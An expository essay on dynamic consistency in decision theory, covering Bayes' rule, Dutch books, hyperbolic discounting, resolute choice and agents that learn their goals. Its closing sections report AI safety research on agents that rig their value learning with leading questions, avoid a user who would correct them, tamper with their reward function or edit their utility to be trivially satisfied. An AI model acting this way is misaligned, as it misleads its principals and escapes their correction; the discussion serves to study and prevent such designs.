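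Some agents that do not maximise expected utility will pay to avoid free evidence. This is usually an argument against their preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends this behaviour, arguing that gathering evidence can be rational for someone who wants true beliefs but irrational as a means to their other ends.

### From consistency to Bayes' rule

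The proof derived dynamic consistency from Bayes' rule, but one can also argue from dynamic consistency to Bayes' rule. Before a free look at the risky arm, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the look succeeding, and 1/3 to both the look and the next pull succeeding. Compare two plans that differ only if the look succeeds, when one pulls the risky arm and the other takes a sure payment of x. Judged before the look, the pull adds 1/3 to the agent's expected payoff and the payment adds x/2, so the agent prefers the pull when x is below 2/3 and the payment when x is above 2/3. To keep these preferences after a success for every x, its new estimate must be exactly 2/3, as Bayes' rule prescribes. If its estimate rose only to 3/5, it would abandon its plan whenever x was between 3/5 and 2/3.

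Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, prove this for expected-utility agents in general. An agent's best plans stay best after each event of positive probability only if its new probabilities are the Bayesian ones. The two authors say they could not find an earlier paper with precisely this result.

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, make a more ambitious argument, which does not start from expected utility. It builds on the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived both expected utility and a prior from axioms about preferences. Savage's agents choose between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Perhaps the most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome unless a certain event occurs, the agent's preference between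 them should not depend on what that shared outcome is. According to Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, Epstein and Le Breton keep Savage's other axioms, replace the sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency, and conclude that the agent must update by Bayes' rule. They also conclude that the agent has a prior, although they do assume that its preferences are based on beliefs of some kind.

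Critics mostly accept the derivation and reject one of its assumptions. Some deny that a reasonable agent's beliefs must be probabilities, often citing choices that only a set of priors seems to explain. Others deny that dynamic consistency is always reasonable. *Conservative Updating* (2021) describes people who are slow to accept new information. Such a person may plan to choose one act if an event occurs, then prefer another after hearing that it has. The paper proposes a weaker axiom that permits these reversals only where the person cannot be sure of making the right decision.

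An agent that seems too cautious may still be following Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study agents that suspect their information may not be genuine. Suppose the agent hears about the free look from a stranger, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the report is genuine and a 40% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. If the stranger reports a success, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 3/5. An observer who took the report at face value would think the agent had updated too little. But the agent expected to update this way, so its plans already allow for it.

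### The Dutch book argument

A more concrete argument for Bayes' rule is that an agent planning to update in any other way can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments* (Skyrms, 1993) discusses a version in which the agent posts the prices it considers fair and everyone knows its updating rule.

Suppose the agent plans to raise its estimate for the risky arm only to 3/5 after a first success. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 20 that pays 30 if the first two pulls succeed, pays nothing if only the first does, and refunds the price if the first fails. That price is fair by the agent's prior, because 1/3 × 30 + 1/2 × 20 = 20. The bookmaker also sells the agent a side bet, for 1, that pays 2 if the first pull succeeds. If the first pull succeeds, the agent values the ticket at 3/5 × 30 = 18, and the bookmaker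 buys it back for that amount.

| | First pull succeeds | First pull fails |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the ticket | −20 | −20 |
| Resale or refund | +18 | +20 |
| Price of the side bet | −1 | −1 |
| Payment from the side bet | +2 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The agent considered every trade fair at the time, but it loses 1 either way. If it planned to raise its estimate too far instead, the bookmaker would reverse the trades. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule would still value the ticket at 20 after a success, so the bookmaker could not profit from these trades.

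This argument assumes that the agent will trade at any price it considers fair, however many other bets it holds, and that it has a settled updating rule which the bookmaker can anticipate. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani credit the classic result to the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis. The result is that an agent that starts out considering every state it is betting on possible, and gradually narrows them down, is safe from Dutch books if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule.

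Critics reply that no bookmaker knows an agent's beliefs this well. Catonini and Lanzani think this matters little, because a bookmaker could find the right bets by trial and error, and an agent in a financial market might put together a losing set of assets without a bookmaker.

Another objection is that the agent could foresee the loss. Before the first pull, it knows that it would sell the ticket back for 18 after a success. The ticket is therefore worth only 1/2 × 18 + 1/2 × 20 = 19 to it, and it should refuse to pay 20. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Skyrms's argument allows for such foresight, and the agent still defeats itself in some specially contrived situations. Suppose it already owns the ticket and knows that someone will offer 18.10 for it after a success. It will accept, because by then it will value the ticket at 18. But it now considers that sale a mistake, so it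 is willing to pay 0.50 to have the offer withdrawn. Declining the offer later would cost nothing, so whatever happens, the agent ends up 0.50 worse off than if it had kept the ticket and declined any offer.

Even if we accept the argument, avoiding every Dutch book may not be worth the loss of flexibility. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, argues that Bayesian agents are consistent but rigid, and that someone whose model fails a statistical test may want to replace it, which Bayes' rule does not allow. An agent that replaces its model only rarely is exposed only to small Dutch books.

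An agent can also be immune to sure losses without understanding its environment. Catonini and Lanzani show that an agent with badly mistaken views about how likely each observation is in each state is still safe from sure losses if it applies Bayes' rule to those views, unless it believes a state is possible after an observation that rules it out. However, it can accept bets that lose on average in every state. In one of their examples, a variant of the Monty Hall game, a host who knows where a prize is opens one of three doors to show that it is not there. A player who wrongly thinks the prize is equally likely to be behind either closed door might pay 0.45 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the prize is behind their own door. If the host assigned that door at random, the true probability is 1/3, and the ticket loses about 0.12 on average wherever the prize is.

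### Branches not taken

When an agent reaches a history, it can no longer reach any of the others. In the proof, the other histories contributed separate terms to the sum, which cancelled when we compared π with π′. An expected-utility agent can therefore ignore the branches it did not take. Economists call this property consequentialism, although the word means something else in ethics. For agents with other preferences, consequentialism is a substantial assumption.

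Many people prefer a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No expected-utility agent can have both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the chances of winning divided by four. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of being allowed to choose between the sure 3,000 and the 80% gamble. In advance, planning to gamble gives them a 20% chance of 4,000, and planning to take the sure money gives them a 25% chance of 3,000, so they plan to gamble. If they then get to choose and consider only what can still happen, they abandon their plan and take the sure 3,000.

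The economist Peter Hammond concludes that these preferences are irrational. What would have happened on another branch is not a consequence of anything the agent can still do. Anything about the past that still matters belongs in the description of the outcomes. Hammond shows that only an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule can be sure, in every possible sequence of decisions, of carrying out the plan it considers best at the start.

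The main step of this argument is short, and Lapied and Toquebeuf (2007), in *Consistent Dynamic Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, prove a version of it. Take two acts that have the same outcome unless event E occurs:

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers the first act in advance if and only if it prefers the first act after learning E.
2. Now replace the outcome that the acts share if E does not occur. By consequentialism, the agent's preference after learning E stays the same, because that outcome can no longer happen.
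3. By dynamic consistency again, its preference in advance stays the same too.

So the shared outcome never mattered, which is the sure-thing principle. Anyone who rejects that principle must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

Another economist, Mark Machina, gives up consequentialism. The person who planned to gamble has already borne a 75% risk of getting nothing. In Machina's view, that risk still matters after it has passed, so the person is not in the same position as someone who was offered the sure 3,000 from the start. They can reasonably stick to the plan and gamble. In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. When the daughter wins the toss, the son points out that their mother still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss.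 The mother sensibly refuses, because she has already tossed the coin.

Hammond's side has a good answer to this example. The toss is part of what happened, so a utility over complete histories can give "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" a higher value than "the daughter gets the treat". The mother then maximises expected utility and has no reason to toss again. The gambler's case is more difficult, because redescribing the outcomes whenever someone violates the sure-thing principle would leave the principle without content. The Stanford Encyclopedia also raises a problem for Machina's side. If a person at the second stage really prefers the sure 3,000, it is unclear what it would mean for them to choose the gamble just to honour a plan, since any concern for honouring plans should already show up in their preferences.

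Hanany and Klibanoff take an intermediate position. They require only that the plan an agent chose remain the best of its options, not that the agent keep its ranking of every other pair of plans. For agents with several priors, they achieve this by letting the update rule depend on the chosen plan and the available alternatives. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* also proposes a weaker form of consistency, which does not imply the full sure-thing principle.

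Even in its original form, Hammond's conclusion depends on which events the agent might learn. Lapied and Toquebeuf explain that if information always arrives in one fixed order, the three steps apply only to events that the agent learns before its last choice. The agent can then depart from expected utility in how it treats any uncertainty that remains after that choice. To rule this out, Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) applies the two assumptions to every possible event. According to Lapied and Toquebeuf, this amounts to assuming that the agent does not care about the order in which it learns things.

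## Discounting that makes an agent revise its plan

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, many of the same people take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter use this example from psychology to introduce a kind of change that doesn't come from learning, since the amounts and dates are the same and the person has received no new information. Unlike the diner who planned to switch to pizza if the pasta was bad, someone who meant to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100 has abandoned their plan.

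The proof that the best plan stays best relies on the agent ranking complete histories by the same utility throughout. That premise fails here because on day 0 the person prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, but on day 30 they prefer the $100.

A discount function can cause this reversal if its weights depend on how far away a reward is. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward n days away has weight 1/(1 + κn), where κ is larger for less patient agents. With κ = 0.2, the values are as follows.

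| | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 100 ÷ 7 = 14.3 | 110 ÷ 7.2 = 15.3 |
| Value on day 30 | 100 | 110 ÷ 1.2 = 91.7 |

Extending a delay from 30 days to 31 lowers the weight by less than 3%, but extending it from zero days to one lowers it by 17%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that other animals reverse their preferences in the same way.

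### Strotz and the constant rate

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep choosing it. A person might give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because it is their birthday, or because the date is close. The weight based on the birthday stays the same whenever they reconsider, but the weight based on closeness changes as the date approaches.

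In Strotz's model, a person has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period, with no uncertainty. Under the best plan, a little extra consumption adds the same weighted utility at every date, since otherwise the person could gain by moving consumption from one date to another. The plan therefore depends only on the ratios between the weights of different dates. A person who plans again later will reach the same plan if those ratios are unchanged.

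Suppose someone decides in 1956 how to divide their consumption between 1957 and 1958. Those years are then one and two years away, but when 1957 arrives, they are zero and one year away. For the person to still prefer the same division, the weight they give to consumption must fall by the same proportion from no delay to one year as from one year to two. The same argument applies to other dates, so every extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor.

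Strotz's person may therefore abandon a plan even when their tastes and circumstances turn out as they expected. Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn through their upbringing to discount at a constant rate.

### Which weights keep a plan stable

Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at time k, to a reward at time t. The agent then values a policy at

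Σ dₖ(t) × (expected reward at time t), summed over all t from k onwards

This covers people who become more farsighted as they grow up. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives the example of children, who plan a few months ahead, and adults, who also think about retirement.

Their theorem says that an agent's plans are stable in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

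dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every t from k onwards

In other words, the later weights must be proportional to the original ones. The theorem also applies to Bayesian learners, because averaging the possible environments, weighted by the prior, gives a single environment with known probabilities.

If the agent multiplies every weight by the same positive number, the value of every policy is multiplied by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

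Any change to the weights other than a rescaling can make the agent revise its plan. After such a change, the weights of some two future dates have a different ratio at time k than they had at the start. Suppose the agent's only choice is between a reward at the earlier date and a reward at the later one, and the rewards make it indifferent by its original weights. By its weights at time k, it prefers one of them. A slight change to one of the rewards can then make it prefer the other by its original weights, while its preference at time k stays the same. In the opening example, the weight of day 31 is 97% of the weight of day 30 at first, and 83% when day 30 arrives. The agent reverses its choice whenever the smaller reward is between 83% and 97% of the larger one, and $100 is 91% of $110. To avoid all such reversals, every pair of dates must keep its original ratio, so the weights of all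 future dates must be rescaled by the same number αₖ.

Strotz's result follows if the weights depend on delay alone. Write w(n) for the weight of a reward n steps away, with w(0) = 1. Comparing the weights at times 1 and 2, the theorem requires that w(n) = α₂ × w(n + 1) for every n. Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α₂, and so

w(n) = γⁿ, where γ = 1/α₂

This is geometric discounting, also called exponential discounting. Once the weights may depend on age, there are other stable choices.

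| Discounting | Weight at time k of a reward at time t | Stable in every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a set date, then 0 | yes |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β > 1 | yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next H steps, counting the current one, then 0 | no |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no |

An agent with power discounting grows more patient without ever changing its plans. With β = 2, it gives the next step's reward 25% of the weight of the current one at time 1, and 83% at time 10. Its plans don't change because at time 1 it already gave 83% as much weight to the reward at time 11 as to the reward at time 10. According to the 2013 paper, growing patience can also help a learner in bandit problems. A Bayesian agent that discounts geometrically eventually stops exploring, because any further benefit would come too late to matter.

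### Uncertain risks and hyperbolic discounting

Geometric discounting can naturally be interpreted as a constant risk of dying, or of losing the reward, at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a popular and similar explanation of hyperbolic discounting, in which the risk is constant but the agent does not know how large it is. On this explanation, the person who takes the $100 might just be responding to uncertainty.

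However, a Bayesian agent with this uncertainty would stick to its plan. Suppose its prior for the daily rate of loss is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. The probability that an offer survives for n days is then exactly 1/(1 + 0.2n), the hyperbolic curve from the opening example. If the offer is still open on day 30, its survival is good evidence that the risk is low. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it survives one more day is 7 ÷ 7.2, or 97%. Waiting for the $110 is then worth about $107, so the agent waits as it intended. Uncertainty about the risk can explain the shape of the curve, but the agent reverses its plan only if it restarts the curve each day and ignores the evidence from the offer's survival.

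### Always one step away

Lattimore and Hutter show with a simple example that unstable weights can leave an agent with no reward at all. At each step, the agent can either collect a reward and finish, or receive nothing and move on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent has a moving horizon of two steps, so it gives equal weight to the current reward and the next one and ignores later ones.

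At the first step the agent can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it moves on again. It keeps postponing in this way at every step, so it never collects anything and its total reward is zero, even though it knows exactly what every action leads to.

An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and then collects 10/11. It eventually collects because its horizon gets closer with every step, whereas the other agent's horizon stays two steps away. A geometric agent also collects. With γ = 0.9, its best plan is to take the 3/4 at the third step. When it reaches that step, it still prefers 3/4 now to 4/5 one step later, which is worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72 after discounting.

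Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seldom seems to cause serious problems, presumably because few games keep offering something slightly better one move later.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested several discount functions in a simulation. At any step, their agent could take a reward of 4 or start spending six steps in a row earning a reward of 1,000. The agent knew all this in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward brought a total of 792, while always working towards the large one brought 33,000.

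Under geometric discounting, the agent never departed from its plan. Under hyperbolic discounting, it departed from its plan at only one of the eleven values of κ tested. At that value, it planned at every step to take the 4 now and start working towards the 1,000 at the next step, and it ended up with 792. The exact value of κ is doubtful, because the paper reports more patience at higher values of κ, the opposite of what its formula implies. At the other ten values, the agent was either patient or impatient throughout. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that unstable weights lead to a change of plan in some environment.

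### When the weights are nearly stable

Small instabilities do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter compare the plan that was best at the start with what the agent does if it plans again at every step, and value both by the original weights. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent's loss is at most

ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T)

Here D(j, k) is the absolute difference between the weights at times j and k, summed over the dates still ahead at the later time. T is the time from which the expected further value of the original plan is at most ε. Each shift in the weights can make the agent prefer a plan that is worse by its previous weights. The loss is at most the size of the shift, and the losses from successive shifts add up. Rescaling the weights does not change the agent's choices, so comparing them is meaningful only once they are on a common scale.

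For example, rounding errors in geometric weights cannot lead to serious mistakes, and neither can cutting the weights off at a great enough depth. If an agent discounts with γ = 0.9 but looks only 100 steps ahead, the bound is less than 0.0005, while the highest possible total is 9.

The bound cannot be much lower in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the current step's reward and a small, equal weight to each later reward. The agent keeps putting off a stream of rewards it could start at any time, and its loss comes close to the bound when the interaction is long.

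### Naive and sophisticated agents

A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes that it will carry it out. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, give the example of a smoker who keeps putting off quitting. Suppose the smoker can quit once a year. Quitting now costs 1, and the cost grows by 65% a year. A smoker who never quits pays the cost at death instead. The smoker discounts hyperbolically, dividing a cost n years away by n + 1:

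| Years until the smoker pays | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at that time | 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| Discounted cost | 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

Each year, the best plan is to quit the following year, so the naive smoker with ten years to live never quits and incurs a penalty of 148 at death.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. The smoker reasons backwards from death. With one or two years left they will not quit, because the cost at death then seems lower than the cost of quitting. With three years left they will, because quitting costs 1 and the cost at death seems to be 1.12. With four or five years left they can wait until there are three. With six years left that is too long to wait, so they will quit then, and for the same reason they will quit with nine years left. A sophisticated smoker with ten years to live therefore plans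 to quit in a year, and does so at a cost of 1.65. They would still like to put it off for one more year, but they know that they would then go on smoking for three.

Lattimore and Hutter describe this as a game between the agent's successive selves, with one player for each step. A solution is a policy that no self would want to depart from if all the others follow it. They prove that a solution exists under fairly mild conditions.

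However, there may be several solutions. In the example with the moving horizon, one is to collect at every odd step, which gives the agent 1/2, and another is to collect at every even step, which gives it 2/3. Both are solutions because a self that is supposed to move on can rely on the next self to collect, while a self that is supposed to collect knows that the next one would not. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, find infinitely many solutions in a model of economic growth under successive governments, which have no way to coordinate their expectations.

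The sophisticated agent has a policy that it will carry out, but that policy may not be best under any single set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter's example has three steps. At the first step, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses between a reward of 3 at the second step and a patient option, which gives 1 at the second step and 3 at the third.

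The agent initially weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values the three plans at 8, 5 and 9. But at the second step it weights the last two steps 3 and 1, so it would take the 3, worth 9, over the patient option, worth 6. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4 at the start. If the tempting 3 were only 1, the agent would choose the patient option at the second step, so it would pass up the 4. Its choice between the 4 and the patient option therefore depends on a third option that it takes in neither case. An agent that simply maximised a weighted sum of rewards would not behave like this unless it was indifferent between the 4 and the patient option.

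Foresight can even make an agent worse off. Suppose an agent can take one prize, worth 4 in the first week, 7 in the second, 12 in the third or 20 in the fourth, and it counts any future prize at half its value. A naive agent holds out for the 20 until the third week, when it takes the 12 because it values the future 20 at only 10. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 12, which is worth only 6 to it in the second week, so it would take the 7 instead. That 7 is worth only 3.5 to it in the first week, so it takes the 4 immediately. He and Zhou (2021) cite a result of this kind by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin in *Who Are I*, but they doubt that it is meaningful to call either type of agent superior, since an agent's selves at different times do not share a standard for comparing the two.

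### Binding oneself in advance

An agent can also take the later choice away. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) mention a recovering alcoholic who pours away their alcohol in the morning because they know they will be short-sighted in the evening.

If there is no uncertainty, an agent can secure the plan that is best at the start by binding itself to it. Strotz thinks people bind themselves less often than one might expect because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also value keeping their options open. This matters especially for a learner, because committing to an action in advance prevents it from responding to what it observes. It would do better to commit to a whole policy, but few contracts or savings plans are that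 flexible.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an AI system that can edit its own utility. If the system gives a reward n steps away the weight 1/(1 + n), it can change this to 1/(1 + n + m), where m is the number of steps since the edit. Every date then keeps the weight it had at the time of the edit, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the system's plans are stable from then on. The system might not do this, for example because its designers have prevented it from changing its utility.

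Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that agents with shifting weights can be rational. Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and free of cycles and it acts on them. An agent can meet these conditions at every moment and still disagree with its earlier self.

### Resolute choice

A resolute agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start, even though nothing forces it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the three approaches using the story of Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens. His first choice is to hear their song untied and then sail home, his second is to get home after the humiliation of being tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island forever. A naive Ulysses sails untied and stays on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied up and gets his second choice. A resolute agent would sail untied and keep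 going. According to the encyclopedia, however, resolute choice is not available to Ulysses, because the song changes what he wants.

The case for resoluteness is stronger when someone's long-term concerns stay the same. *Dynamic Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person who wants to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time a payment is due. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves their concerns, even if it sometimes recommends an action that doesn't. The saver does better by sticking to a plan, and avoids the expense of an arrangement that forces them to save. Michael Bratman adds that a rational planner considers how they will see their choices at the end of the plan, when the saver would regret having given in every time.

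Strotz gives a partial reason for letting the earlier self have the final say. He thinks people judge fairly well between two dates when both are far away. Someone deciding in 1955 how to divide their money between 1960 and 1970 has no immediate pleasure to distort the comparison. But Strotz does not endorse resolute choice, because he thinks it is irrational to follow a plan that is no longer best by the agent's present weights just because it used to be.

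Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink it, and you may keep it whether you drink or not. By then you have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention at all. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that you should form the intention and then drink the toxin. Many people find this absurd. (Updateless choice, which a later section discusses, applies a similar idea to plans that new evidence would otherwise overturn.)

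Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that resisting temptation may not require resoluteness. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web loses nothing by surfing for one more second, but will not finish the memo if they surf too long. They do not need to stop at a planned time, as long as they stop early enough. This works for the memo because there are many acceptable moments to stop. But the person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow makes only one decision, and cannot make up for a bad choice later.

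## Agents that learn what their goal is

An assistant that does not know what its employer wants will pursue different things as it finds out. Its goal seems to change, but the proof that the best plan stays best requires a fixed utility. Whether the proof still applies depends on the agent's design, and the answer differs between two designs that sound similar.

An agent with a fixed utility treats its employer's wishes as one more unknown fact, like the payout rate of the risky arm. Let w stand for what the employer might want, and u(h, w) for how good the complete history h is if they want w. The agent then scores h as

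U(h) = Σ P(w | h) × u(h, w)

where P(w | h) comes from Bayes' rule. The function U stays the same throughout, so the proof applies, however often the agent changes its mind about the employer.

In the other design, a learning process turns the history into a goal, and the agent maximises whatever goal the process has produced. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that such an agent already has values while it learns new ones. Those values can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process.

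### Honest and leading questions

Suppose the employer's goal is either A or B, each with probability 1/2. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10 if it is A and 6 if it is B, and pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing. The agent can ask an honest question, which reveals the right goal, or a leading question, which always gets the answer "A".

| | True expected value | By the goal the agent ends up with | By the goal it starts with |
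|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue A without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the honest question | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Ask the leading question | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The agent with a fixed utility chooses by true expected value, so it asks the honest question. The leading question would give it no information, because the employer would answer "A" regardless and the posterior would stay at 1/2.

For the agent with a changing goal, the answer "A" makes A its goal. If it judges plans by the goal it will end up with, it asks the leading question, which guarantees it a score of 10, while the employer loses 3 on average. This agent is still dynamically consistent, because its score depends only on the complete history, but its plan is bad for the employer.

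The proof fails if the agent always judges plans by the goal it has at the time. Before it asks anything, its goal is an equal mixture of A and B. Under this mixture, pursuing A is worth 5 and pursuing B is worth 3, so the agent plans to pursue A. If it then hears an honest "B", it drops that plan. An agent that foresees this will avoid the honest question, which is worth only 4 under the mixture.

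### Dewey's value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a general form for agents that learn their utility, and named them value learners. A value learner scores each history it might bring about by the goals it would then consider likely:

value of π = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(G | h) × G(h)

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over possible goals G, and G(h) is the value of history h under goal G. The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. The post argues that to deliver it properly, the drone must judge each action by the utility it will have afterwards. It also argues that a value learner cannot simply reprogram itself to be satisfied, because P(G | h) is an abstract part of the learner's definition and no physical change can alter it.

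However, the leading question requires no reprogramming. An agent following Dewey's formula asks the leading question if it treats every "A" as conclusive when computing P(G | h), and the honest one if it computes P(G | h) from Bayes' rule and a correct account of how the employer answers.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact conditions on P(G | h). A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's beliefs about its goal follow entirely from its beliefs about the environment E:

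P(G | h) = Σ P(G | E) × P(E | h)

A process is unriggable if, after any history, the agent's final goal is the same on average for every policy. The process in the employer example is riggable, because the honest question leads on average to an equal mixture of A and B, while the leading question leads to A. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since an agent's posteriors average to its prior whatever it does.

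The paper's main example is a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. If the parents are sure to agree, the child is discovering a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, not just on the environment.

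An agent can exploit this kind of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, it has a 1/2 chance of ending up with the goal "White wins", so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

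Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. The uninfluenceable process may need some strange goals. For the child whose parents answer independently, the goal when both would say "banker" becomes 3/2 times the banker's reward minus 1/2 times the doctor's. The theorem also covers the chess agent, so losing on purpose can be optimal even under an uninfluenceable process. Uninfluenceability stops an agent from steering its goal, but the designers still have to make sure the goal is sensible.

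Riggable processes allow worse mistakes. Suppose asking the leading question lowers the score by 1, whichever goal is right. Asking and then pursuing A scores lower on both goals than pursuing A without asking. An agent that judges by its final goal asks anyway, because it then scores 9 instead of 5. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if one can replace its goals with others, preserving mixtures, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore be harmless with one set of goals but do a lot of harm with another.

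One remedy is to base the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in the next hour can write in the envelope itself. Tampering with the envelope achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

They tested this in a small simulated world, where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step takes 0.1 off the score. The father is closer than the mother. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an equal mixture of the two goals. The counterfactual agent's correct goal is whatever the mother would say, and the true scores below use that standard for both agents.

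| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

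When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent maximizes its own score by never asking. The mother's answer is right only by stipulation, but the agents learned this behaviour through an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) recommends that agents keep updating their reward function as they interact with their designers, which makes it less important to get the function right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

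### Keeping or changing one's utility function

An agent that can edit its own utility function might make that function easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that discovers a command for setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. If the program judges each future step by the utility function it will have then, using the command is optimal. If it judges by its present utility function but ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent to the command and might use it by accident. If it judges by its present utility function and foresees those effects, it leaves the command alone, because using it would make the program stop trying to win.

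*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent will not change its utility function if it requires the change to be a strict improvement by its current one. Everitt and colleagues later proved that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes, at least after the histories it actually reaches.

The same foresight makes an agent resist learning if learning would change its utility. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. The agent that avoided the honest question to keep a score of 5 instead of 4 had this motive.

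*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several agent designs in one small world. The agent's reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. A user will correct this to diamonds if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the reward function. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A sophisticated agent, which takes its later goals into account when planning, avoids the user and collects rocks. A naive agent plans as if its present goal will last, so it neither avoids the user nor changes the reward function, and ends up collecting diamonds. An agent with a fixed utility that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible.

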